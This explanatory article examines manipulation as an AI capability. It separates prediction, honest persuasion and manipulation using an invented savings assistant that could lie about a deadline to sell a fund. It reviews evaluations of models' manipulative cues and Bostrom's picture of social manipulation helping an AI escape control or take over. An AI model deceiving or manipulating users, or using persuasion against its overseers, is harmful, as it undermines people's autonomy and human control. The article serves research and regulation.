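# Manipulation as an AI capability, and how it differs from predicting or understanding people

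## What it means to predict, persuade and manipulate a person

Manipulation, as an AI capability, is the ability to change what people believe or do by bypassing or weakening their reasoning. It is related to the abilities to predict what people will do, understand why they do it, and change their minds with good arguments. These abilities are easy to confuse, partly because most experiments record only whether people changed their minds, but not why.

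The subject is older than AI. Philosophers came to it largely through medical ethics, because a patient whom a doctor has manipulated into an operation has arguably not consented to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) names a 1986 history of informed consent as one of the earliest sustained discussions. Interest grew after 2016 with the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a data firm whose critics accused it of profiling voters and aiming advertisements at their weak points. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argued that anyone who knows a person's habits, finances, health and friends can work out where and when that person is vulnerable. Language models then added automated conversation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut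 and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that a chatbot can adjust its approach after every reply. Over a long exchange, it can also influence someone in steps too small to notice.

### The basic terms

Predicting a person means estimating what she will believe or do, without acting to change it. Understanding her means having a model of the beliefs, wants and feelings that explain her behaviour, which psychologists call theory of mind. A system can predict people without understanding them. For example, a bank's statistical model may accurately forecast how many customers will close their accounts in March but contain nothing about why any of them would.

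Influence is any change that one party causes in another's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence through communication, whether honest or not. Honest persuasion relies on true reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, though philosophers disagree about how to define this precisely; the main candidates are hidden influence, trickery and pressure. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a common means of manipulation, but someone can also manipulate a friend by playing on her guilt without telling her anything false.

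Coercion is different because it removes options. Susser and colleagues describe it as constraining a person's choices until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants, and they note that people usually know when someone is coercing them. Nudging keeps every option available but changes how the options are presented. The term comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose best-known example is a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level. Whether nudges manipulate people is unsettled. Susser and colleagues think that some do, such as placing food at eye level, which is meant to work without the diner noticing. They think others do not, such as a nutrition label, which gets the diner to stop and think.

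### A warning about usage

The literature does not use these words consistently, and "persuasion" causes the most confusion. El-Sayed and colleagues, who acknowledge the disagreement, use it as an umbrella term for rational persuasion, manipulation, and the many messages that mix the two, like those of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise but also shames the client about his body. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, also count manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. Susser and colleagues instead reserve "persuasion" for offering reasons that a person can think about and evaluate, which makes it the opposite of manipulation. Felix Simon (2026) uses the word the same way in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, and complains that people often conflate persuasion with manipulation. *DISARM-ing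 the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats the two as overlapping but not equivalent.

The word "manipulation" is also used inconsistently. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues use it more or less as a synonym for influence, and their list of manipulation tactics includes reasoning with someone. The risk analysis in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) puts persuasion and manipulation under a single heading and counts a significant shift of opinion as success at both, so its success rate of 98.8% for the model Gemini 3 Pro doesn't show whether the model argued well or cheated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, but doesn't apply this definition consistently. Its table of estimates of "model manipulation capabilities"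 includes an experiment in which conversations with an AI system lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and a note beside that entry calls it an example of "arguably beneficial persuasion".

From here on, persuasion means any attempt to influence people through communication, including both honest persuasion and manipulation through words. This wide usage is more convenient because it gives a name to what the experiments measure.

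### Dana and the savings assistant

An invented case helps distinguish the abilities. An AI assistant helps Dana manage her savings. If the assistant doesn't mention a certain high-fee fund, there is a 10% chance that she will move her money into it. Three messages would change that chance.

| What the assistant tells Dana | Chance that she moves her money | Change from saying nothing |
|---|---|---|
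| Nothing about the fund | 10% | none |
| An accurate comparison of fees | 6% | 4 points lower |
| A selection of true but favourable facts | 22% | 12 points higher |
| An invented deadline for joining | 35% | 25 points higher |

The percentages mean that among 1,000 customers just like Dana, 100 would move their money with no message and 350 would do so after hearing about the deadline. The deadline accounts for the extra 250. Nobody could pick out those 250 afterwards, because all 350 would have done the same thing. For Dana herself, nobody could observe more than one row of the table.

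Suppose first that the assistant reports only the 10%. It is then predicting what Dana would do if left alone. The figure may come from records of customers with similar ages and balances. Even if it is exactly right, it does not establish what she would do if someone told her that the fund was about to close.

An assistant that can estimate all four figures knows much more, because it knows the likely consequences of its own possible actions. It may have the figures because the company once sent each message to a large random group of customers and counted how many moved their money. In that case it has four numbers but no explanation for them. Or it may have a model of Dana as someone who has never looked at the fees, hates to miss out and trusts what the assistant tells her. Only this second assistant understands her, and the difference would show if someone proposed a fourth message that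 nobody had tried, because the first assistant would have no data on it. Neither assistant has done anything to Dana yet, and a consumer adviser could use the same four figures to decide which sales pitch to warn her about.

Steering begins when the assistant picks a message because it expects that message to bring about a chosen outcome. Let P(m) be the chance that Dana moves her money after message m. If the goal is to sell the fund, the assistant picks the message with the highest P(m), which is the deadline, at 35%. If it must also say nothing false, its best option is the selection of favourable facts, at 22%. If the goal is to keep Dana's costs down, it picks the message with the lowest P(m), which is the fee comparison. The estimates and the method of choice are the same in all three cases. Steering can therefore be completely honest, and an assistant that uses an accurate table of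 fees to steer Dana towards the cheaper option has not manipulated her.

The assistant that picks the invented deadline both manipulates and deceives Dana. She may reason well from what she has heard, but she starts from a false premise and gives herself less time to check the fees. False urgency is one of eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues look for in their tests, along with appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false promises.

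The message made up of favourable facts is harder to classify. Every sentence in it is true and Dana can check each one, but she cannot check what the assistant left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that even purely informational nudges might manipulate people through the choice of what to present. If the assistant chose the facts so that Dana would conclude that the fund is cheap, it deceived her, because it deliberately used true statements to cause a false belief. If she is only less well informed than she might have been, whether the message is manipulative depends on which account of manipulation is used.

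Dana's case also illustrates two neighbouring concepts, coercion and nudging. An assistant would be coercing her if it locked her out of her savings until she agreed to join the fund, and nudging her if it placed the fund at the top of the list on her screen.

### Capability, propensity and efficacy

Whether an assistant can send Dana the false deadline, how often it does so, and how much difference it makes are separate questions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do.

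A system may fail at a task merely because nothing has prompted it to attempt the task, so "capability" here means what a system can do when something directs or motivates it to. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried" (their quotation marks). Testers usually instruct the system to do the task and observe the result.

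Propensity is how often a system does something under given conditions. Methods for measuring it lag behind those for capability. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), most indicators of propensity aggregate a bias or tendency, without a formal model like the ones that relate a system's ability to the difficulty of a task. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured the propensity to manipulate. They gave the model Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy and had another language model check its replies for the eight cues. When they told the model to use such cues, at least one appeared in 30.3% of its replies. When they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation, the share was 8.8%. The model's propensity to manipulate varied with its instructions, so neither figure describes it in general.

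Efficacy is how much an attempt changes what people believe or do, compared with a control group. For Dana and customers like her, the efficacy of the deadline is 25 percentage points. Akbulut and colleagues report efficacy as odds ratios. The odds that Dana moves her money are 10 to 90 with no message and 35 to 65 with the deadline, and the second divided by the first is about 4.8. Her chance of moving it rises by a smaller factor, 3.5, from 10% to 35%. When a message makes an outcome more likely, the odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of chances.

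The choice of control group can matter just as much. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group turned over information cards that themselves leaned towards one option. If Dana's control group had received the favourable facts, at 22%, the measured efficacy of the deadline would shrink from 25 points to 13, even though the deadline and the people who heard about it were the same.

In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues (its propensity) did not consistently predict how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour (its efficacy). They call this efficacy "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" because the honest parts of a conversation may have caused some of the changes.

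### Thresholds and tiers

Developers and governments use such measurements to decide how strictly to treat a system. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers stricter safeguards or rules. Many developers write thresholds into what Bengio and colleagues call frontier AI safety frameworks. In these frameworks, companies typically commit to taking certain precautions if a model can do certain things. A tier is a class of AI systems subject to the same rules, and rule-makers usually order tiers by risk.

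A rule-maker might require special approval for any savings assistant that can raise the share of customers who buy a product by at least 20 percentage points. Dana's assistant would meet this threshold if testers let it say anything (25 points), but not if they forbade false statements (12 points). Such a threshold is therefore of little use unless it specifies the test conditions. The rule-maker might instead limit propensity, such as how often the assistant invents deadlines without being asked to. Or it might ignore both capability and propensity and put every assistant that handles people's savings in one tier.

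### Three views of manipulation

Some hold that manipulation is a distinct way of influencing people, different in kind from giving them reasons. Susser and colleagues hold a version of this view that centres on hidden influence. Others see manipulation as general planning ability applied to people. This is close to the prediction in *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) that very advanced systems would develop psychological modelling and manipulation because both are useful for almost any goal. Still others hold that manipulation depends more on conduct and setting than on capability. Simon gives part of the argument for this when he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. These views differ on whether a system that understands people well already has what it needs to steer them, and on whether manipulative methods achieve more than honest ones.

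## The view that manipulation is a distinct way of influencing people

Suppose the fund in Dana's case really does close on Friday, and the assistant tells her so in the same words it used when it made the deadline up. Among customers like her, the share who move their money again rises from 10% to 35%. This time the assistant has told Dana something she would want to know rather than tricking her, but someone who recorded only the 25-point rise could not tell the two cases apart.

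People who regard manipulation as a distinct way of influencing others think an influence is manipulative because of how it works, regardless of how much it changes. An honest warning about a fraud may change a great deal without being manipulative, and a manipulative message may change nothing.

The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers". For that purpose, a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Honest persuasion is therefore more limited than manipulation. If the fund is staying open, an honest assistant cannot claim there is a deadline, however well that would work. If the assistant knows the fund is a poor choice for Dana, it can honestly say little in the fund's favour.

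This also helps explain why people object to manipulation that does them good. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who picks the first wording to get a patient to agree may have manipulated her, even if he is right about the operation and she recovers. According to the encyclopedia, few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does. Susser and colleagues acknowledge that online manipulation can cost people money, but they argue that the deeper harm is the loss of autonomy, which is roughly a person's ability to make her own decisions for her own reasons.

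### Three accounts, tested on three cases

If manipulation is defined by its mechanism, the definition has to specify that mechanism. According to the encyclopedia, everyday manipulative tactics such as guilt trips and exaggeration leave the target thinking, but less well. They would therefore not count as manipulation under the simplest account, which requires the influence to bypass reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Three other accounts are more promising, and they give different results in particular cases.

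One test case comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, and Klenk (2021) emphasizes it in *(Online) manipulation*. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous, and he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. It is obvious what he is doing, but she feels very guilty and cancels. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives another case, in which someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real, recent plane crashes. In the last case, Dana's money is already in the high-fee fund, and the assistant tells her a kind lie, inventing a deadline to hurry her into a cheaper one.

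Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. It usually works by finding and exploiting a weakness in how someone makes decisions, such as a bias or a fear. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, happen in the open. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* still uses this account, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective that is also hidden from them.

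On this account, the plane crashes are a case of manipulation because the listener hears the facts but not why the speaker chose them. The kind lie is also manipulation, because good intentions don't affect whether an influence is hidden. The account doesn't require anyone to say anything false. Suppose a man agrees that he should drink less, and his friends secretly arrange for him to come across accurate articles about the calories in alcohol. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would say that his friends have manipulated him.

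Their view has more trouble with the guilt trip. Janice can see what her father is doing, so by their account he has not manipulated her. They accept this result, and say that if she could have resisted, she gave in to a bad reason, and if she could not, he coerced her. But people ordinarily count guilt trips as manipulation, along with nagging and peer pressure, which are also hard to miss. And "coerced" is an odd word for what happened to Janice, who could still have gone to New York.

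Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be successfully hidden, whether someone is a manipulator depends on how alert the target is, or even on luck. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride by asking what her colleagues would think if they saw her in that car would have manipulated her only if she failed to see through him. Klenk adds that this view puts some of the blame on victims and encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. A partial answer is to reserve "manipulation" for attempts that succeed and still call the salesman's pitch a manipulative practice, meaning one that a reasonable person would expect to succeed. This addresses the salesman's case but not Janice's.

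Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, proposed a different account in 1996. On his account, manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Deception is the kind of manipulation that concerns beliefs. The kind lie is manipulation because it gives Dana a false belief. The talk of plane crashes is manipulation even if the listener believes nothing false, because it makes her dwell on rare events and fear them more than they warrant. But the man who reads the articles about alcohol ends up with true beliefs about something relevant, so his friends have not manipulated him.

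Whether Mike manipulates Janice depends on whether her guilt is excessive, and by whose standard. Noggle's 1996 account uses the manipulator's own standard. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls accounts of this type influencer-centered. In Barnhill's story, Mike sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty. By his own standard he is only correcting her feelings, so on this account he has not manipulated her. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, by which an adult probably has no reason to feel extremely guilty about a holiday. Both standards have problems. The manipulator's standard excuses anyone who is sincere enough, while an objective one seems to count people who honestly pass on a mistake as manipulators.

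Nagging is a problem for both versions, because it can work without creating any false belief or unsuitable feeling. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover it, arguing that manipulation works by inducing a mistake and that giving in to pressure against one's better judgement is one kind of mistake. The encyclopedia leaves open whether this is convincing. One doubt is that a parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging may not be making a mistake, since they may have reasonably decided that peace is worth the money.

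Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. One party manipulates another if and only if she aims to get him to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to him any reasons to do, think or feel it. The test is whether she would have used the method even if it revealed no such reasons. Klenk applies it to the reminders that Headspace, a meditation app, sends to its users. The designers are not manipulating anyone if they chose the reminders because the reminders show people why a moment of calm is worth having, but they are if they would have sent them even if they didn't show this, to keep people using the app.

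Talking about plane crashes fails this test if the speaker would have told any story that worked. The kind lie also fails, because the message doesn't show Dana her good reason to switch, even if that reason influenced the assistant's choice of message. Klenk makes the same point about parents of young children and officials who design nudges. Klenk also counts the guilt trip as manipulation, since carelessness does not need to be hidden. This seems less certain, because if Mike thinks his fear is a real reason for Janice to stay at home, and wants her to see it, he is not obviously careless about reasons.

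| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Carelessness about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open guilt trip | Not manipulation | Manipulation if the guilt is excessive | Manipulation, according to Klenk |
| True but misleading facts about plane crashes | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Kind lie about a deadline | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Accurate articles that friends secretly plant | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation only if they would have planted anything that worked |

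The accounts agree that lies and misleading selections of facts are manipulative, even when the motive is kind. They disagree about open pressure and about secret influence that leaves people better informed. Klenk's careless-influence account is the broadest. Under it, much ordinary selling is manipulative, and coercion may be too. Klenk accepts this because manipulation, on this account, is not always wrong. But a rule-maker who wants the word to cover only conduct worth restricting would need a narrower definition.

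### Systems that may have no intentions

All three accounts describe what a manipulator aims at or cares about, so they are hard to apply to software. The encyclopedia gives the example of an algorithm that tries different content and notifications and keeps whatever makes people stay on a platform longer. It could easily settle on methods that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One response is that manipulation doesn't require intention. Another is that it does, so the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. A compromise is that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense, or that its designers manipulate people by taking too little care over what it might learn to do.

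The requirement may be too strict even for humans. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get her way and be reckless about how she does it. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan seems to be manipulating them, although she doesn't consciously intend to. Young children also manipulate their parents before they can make complicated plans.

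Carroll and colleagues break the question into four criteria, which they call incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. Researchers can find incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows running from the system's choices, through their effects, to its reward. If one of these paths runs through a user's beliefs or preferences, the system has an incentive to influence them. For example, a recommender system rewarded over many days has an incentive to change its users in ways that make later rewards easier to get. But a system may never act on an incentive, and it can behave manipulatively without one, for instance by imitating manipulative people in its training data. An incentive to influence people is also not necessarily an incentive to manipulate them. Carroll and colleagues mention a tutoring system that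 chooses the order of maths exercises, which has an incentive to change what its students believe and would be useless without one.

They define intent without making any claim about minds. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This is meant to distinguish systematic manipulation from accidental manipulation. Some of the formal tests they discuss are hard to apply because they require knowing what the system expects to happen and what it values, and neither can be read directly from a language model. A more practical test is to change how people respond and see whether the system adapts. Suppose testers give Dana's assistant a group of customers who ignore deadlines but like flattery. If it switches to flattery and keeps selling the fund, its choice of message depends on what the message achieves. This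 is evidence of planning, though weaker evidence if training has already taught it a separate habit for each type of customer.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The obvious way to measure it is to ask people whether they are aware, but they may be wrong, and the question may prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear what they would need to know. They might not know how the system makes decisions, how its developer trained it, or even that a system is involved. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires some covertness, which again raises the problem of the guilt trip. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies their framework to the European Union's law on AI, treats covertness more cautiously, as a good but sometimes counterproductive proxy for manipulation.

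Harm is the hardest of the four to measure neutrally. On one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Applying this definition requires estimating how she would have changed without the system. That is a more sensible baseline than her condition before she encountered it, because people change anyway, often for the better. Somebody still has to judge which changes are bad, and for political opinions that judgement will be controversial.

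Of these criteria, incentives, covertness and harm can be applied without settling anything about a system's inner states. Incentives depend on the training set-up, which outsiders can rarely examine, while covertness depends on what the user knows and harm on what happens to her. Intent can be applied this way only if it is defined by behaviour. Incentives and harm avoid the dispute about inner states most easily, but they are the least informative about how an influence works, since incentives suggest why a system might manipulate and harm concerns the result. Covertness and intent therefore matter most to the view that manipulation is a distinct way of influencing people.

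Testers can also apply Klenk's test without making assumptions about minds. They could instruct the assistant to sell the fund, then tell it in half of the conversations that the fund closes on Friday and in the other half that the fund will stay open. If the assistant announces a deadline equally often in both halves, its announcements do not depend on whether Dana has a reason to hurry. Klenk doubted that machines could ever aim to reveal reasons, partly because of a 2018 argument that most AI systems could not understand causes. That argument is weak evidence about today's language models, and this experiment would provide better evidence.

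### A scheme based on mechanisms

El-Sayed and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, avoid the problem of intention by classifying a system's outputs. Their category of rational persuasion is close to honest persuasion. They define manipulative outputs as those that influence people by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. This definition requires neither intention nor concealment, so it can cover an open guilt trip, which works against a person's reasoning even though she notices it.

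They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the way a system influences someone, and outcome harm comes from what she believes or does as a result. On their view, manipulation always involves process harm because it damages the person's autonomy or the integrity of her thinking. Rational persuasion does not, but both can cause outcome harm. For example, a system might use good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and she might then develop an eating disorder. In Dana's case, the kind lie does process harm even if she saves money.

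AI companies' policies have mostly addressed outcomes, for instance by forbidding content that encourages self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that outcomes are often hard to foresee. Advice to count calories may help one person but endanger another who is already underweight. A harmful process is easier to identify in advance and may cause many bad outcomes. The practical reason to examine how influence works is that a developer can inspect a system's messages before anyone acts on them.

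Their scheme groups the features that make AI systems persuasive into six mechanisms: trust and rapport, human-like traits, personalisation, deception, manipulative strategies, and changes to how choices are presented. Some are much more harmful in themselves than others. Personalisation does little process harm on its own. A system can use what it knows about a user's history of burnout to give them better reasons to take a holiday, but it can also use its knowledge that a user is anxious to frighten them more effectively.

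The eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues test for come from this work. They consulted independent experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, and chose the cues that seemed most important for detecting threats to a person's ability to deliberate. In each of the invented examples below, Dana's assistant is trying to sell her the high-fee fund.

| Cue | What the assistant might tell Dana |
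|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "Your children will pay for it if you don't join." |
| Appeal to fear | "People who keep their money where yours is end up with nothing." |
| Othering and maligning | "The only people who criticise this fund are snobs who despise ordinary savers." |
| Inducing doubt in one's environment | "You can't rely on your sister or the newspapers about money." |
| Inducing doubt in one's perception | "I never told you the fee was 2%. You must have misread it." |
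| False promise | "This fund cannot lose money." |
| Social conformity pressure | "Everyone else your age has already joined." |
| False urgency or scarcity | "The fund closes tonight," when it does not. |

The list leaves out cherry-picking, which El-Sayed and colleagues include among the ways of changing how choices are presented. A tester who looked only for these eight cues could find nothing wrong with a message containing only facts that favour the fund. Yet all three philosophical accounts treat a deliberately misleading selection of facts as manipulation.

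### The same words can be honest or manipulative

The main objection to this approach is that most of the sentences in the table would be honest in other circumstances. "The fund closes tonight" is useful information if it is true. A frightening message may be what someone needs if she is about to send her savings to a fraudster. Even an appeal to guilt may be fair if the person is planning something seriously wrong. Whether a sentence is manipulative also depends on the listener. El-Sayed and colleagues say that an argument in technical language that the listener cannot understand is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. So the assistant's explanation of fees could be honest if given to an accountant but manipulative if given to Dana. According to the objection, if everything depends on who is talking to whom, manipulation is not a distinct method.

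The reply is that the same is true of lying. "I was at home last night" can be a lie from one person and the truth from another, but lying and telling the truth are still different things. The three accounts define manipulation by whether the speaker hides the influence, whether the listener's beliefs and feelings suit the situation, or whether the speaker would have used the method without a good reason behind it, rather than by the sentence used. A transcript may not answer these questions, but testers who know the facts and can vary them are better able to.

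This reply is convincing for clear cases but less helpful when a message mixes good evidence with pressure. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", and some critics deny that any principled line separates counsel from manipulation. Even if such a line exists, it separates kinds of conduct, and different kinds of conduct may rely on the same ability. For example, an assistant that can tell Dana about a real deadline already has the words it needs to invent one.

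## The view that manipulation is general planning ability applied to people

Manipulation may need no ability of its own if an assistant can use the same words for a real deadline and an invented one. On this view, a system that can work out which actions lead to which results can use that ability to plan a delivery route, win at chess or influence people. Because many results depend on what people believe and do, proponents expect that sooner or later misleading somebody will be the most effective step. They think a capable planner will take that step whenever it serves the goal, even if nobody trained it to manipulate, unless something prevents it.

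### Social manipulation as a strategic ability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human abilities. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to one of its chapters, he lists six "superpowers" that might matter most to an AI system trying to take over the world: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. Social manipulation would help it win support, get people to do what it needs and escape their control. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

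Bostrom thinks that a system with a few narrow skills could use them to acquire others. For example, a system that was very good at AI research could build its own social skills. A good enough planner could therefore gain the ability to manipulate if it lacked it. This is a weaker claim than saying that planning and manipulation are the same ability, and the separate place of social manipulation on the list might suggest that it is a separate faculty.

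A system that plans well would also have a reason to manipulate people, because influence over them is useful for almost any goal. *Online Influence Campaigns* adds, citing the researcher Kaj Sotala, that a system could cause a catastrophe by manipulating only a few people if they were powerful enough. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* about strict hierarchies, where whoever influences the leader influences everyone below. They compare superhuman persuasion to an adult talking a child into something that is bad for the child. They also suggest that a superintelligent system might find ways of manipulating people that nobody has prepared for, just as Go programs found strategies that the best players had not foreseen.

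The comparison with Go supports the planning view, because the programs found those strategies largely through search and practice rather than by copying people. But the rules of Go fit on a page, so a program can play as many practice games as its computers allow. A system can't repeat the same conversation with the same person a million times, and practising on a simulated person helps only if the simulation is accurate.

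Critics have questioned whether intelligence brings this kind of power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over the world. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in the reading-group guide, replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) argues that Bostrom's superpowers should be judged as specific tasks, some of which may be much harder to improve at than others. A system could then become brilliant at research while remaining mediocre at manipulation. These objections count against the claim that the ability to manipulate comes automatically with intelligence, but not against the claim that a planner will use that ability once it has it.

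### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the planning view a more general basis in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book warning against superintelligent AI. They divide the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards chosen outcomes. The stock market predicts in a narrow domain, because today's share prices are good estimates of tomorrow's. The chess program Stockfish steers the game to checkmate whatever its human opponent tries.

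Predictions can be scored against what happens, but some scoring rules reward false certainty. Suppose the true chance that Dana will move her money is 10%, and a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to whatever she then does. An honest answer of 10% would score 0.82 on average, but an answer of 0% would score 0.90. If the score is instead the logarithm of that probability, the best answer on average is the true 10%, and answering 0% risks an infinitely bad score. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that two systems with the same information will tend to make the same predictions as they improve.

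Steering has no standard comparable to accuracy, because the skill doesn't determine the goal. As they put it, "Accuracy converges; steering does not." Two equally good generals can fight on opposite sides. But much of the skill is the same whatever the goal, so an assistant that has learned to steer customers towards cheap funds may already have most of what it needs to steer them towards expensive ones.

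Yudkowsky and Soares support the division with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilities for its beliefs and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The probabilities can be right or wrong, but the utility function can assign any values to outcomes, so a system could be excellent at steering and still steer people toward terrible outcomes. The theorem does not show that skill transfers from one subject to another. Stockfish, for example, steers chess games better than any human but cannot persuade anyone.

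### From predicting Dana to steering her

Steering requires a different probability estimate than prediction does. Let x be Dana's situation and y the event that she moves her money. A predictor estimates P(y | x), the probability of y given x, which is 10% if the assistant says nothing. A steering system needs P(y | do(m), x), the probability that she moves her money if the system itself sends message m. The "do" notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, separates the effect of causing something from what can be inferred by observing it.

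A message's success rate in past records can differ greatly from the rate the assistant would get by sending it. Suppose human salespeople used to send the deadline message mainly to customers who sounded keen on the phone, and the records don't show who sounded keen. Among customers like Dana, one in five is keen. The deadline persuades 75% of keen customers and 25% of the others, so if the assistant sends it to all of them, 35% will move their money. But if four in five of the customers who received it in the past were keen, the records will show that 65% of recipients moved theirs. A predictor that learned from these records could forecast the salespeople's success rate perfectly and still overestimate the assistant's by 30 percentage points. To correct the error, it would need an experiment or a good enough model of why customers act as they do.

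Once a system has these estimates, it can calculate how to steer Dana. Let U(y) be the value, under the system's goal, of Dana doing y. The system chooses the message m with the highest expected value, which is the sum of P(y | do(m), x) × U(y) over everything she might do.

Suppose the company earns $200 from each customer who joins the fund, and the assistant's goal is to maximise the company's earnings. For each customer who receives it, the selection of favourable facts is worth an average of $44 (22% of $200), and the false deadline is worth $70 (35%). The assistant will therefore lie unless fines for lying average more than $26 per message. The formula doesn't include Dana's reasoning, and truth matters only through its effect on earnings. On Klenk's account, the assistant would therefore be manipulating Dana even if the most effective message happened to be honest.

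A system that can only predict would need four additions before it could manipulate Dana.

| Addition to prediction | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the effects of its own messages | The system forecasts that 10% of customers like Dana will move their money, but doesn't know which message would change that |
| A goal that depends on what she does | It can report all four figures, but has no reason to prefer any message |
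| A channel to her | It can identify the false deadline as the best message, but cannot send it |
| No effective constraint on means | It sends only the messages that the constraint allows |

An honest adviser also needs the first three. She has to know which explanations Dana will follow, want Dana to choose well and be able to talk to her. On the planning view, then, a manipulator has no ability that an honest adviser lacks, and differs only in lacking the constraint of honesty. This is the best argument for the view, because developers have ordinary commercial reasons to give an assistant the first three, but they have to add honesty separately.

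An effective rule against manipulation is hard to add because a planner that may not use its best method will look for the next best one. If a company forbids its AI assistant to make false statements, the assistant will send customers only the favourable facts. If the company then requires a complete list of fees, the assistant might put the list where few customers will read it.

The argument is weaker on knowledge of how messages affect people. Even if planning is a general ability, knowing what a message will do to Dana is knowledge about people, and a system could be very good at planning without having much of it. The planning view holds only if a capable system will acquire that knowledge anyway.

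### An AI system that only predicts

If manipulation is prediction with certain additions, a system without those additions should be safe. In a 2025 paper, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose such a system, called Scientist AI. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals and act only by giving probabilities. One part of it would propose causal explanations for the available data and weigh them against each other. Another would use those explanations to estimate how probable Y is, given X. Such a system could predict that a salesman will lie to Dana without itself lying to her.

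Scientist AI's design is meant to keep goals out in two ways, and the first is in how it handles training data. Human writing is full of people trying to get what they want, and a system that learns to imitate it may pick up the same habits. Scientist AI would therefore treat most texts as evidence that somebody said something. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The system would record that the company said so and treat whether the product is safe as a separate question.

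The other concerns training. A second paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), requires the training to be "consequence-invariant". The system learns to explain a fixed set of data, and its training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone reads it. By contrast, a chatbot whose training rewards high user ratings has an incentive to please users. If Scientist AI predicts that Dana has a 10% chance of moving her money, its training does not reward the system if she does.

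Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that prediction can be separated from steering toward goals. Someone who wants to predict the physical world may have to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering. They conclude that a system superhumanly good at prediction will have learned to pursue goals.

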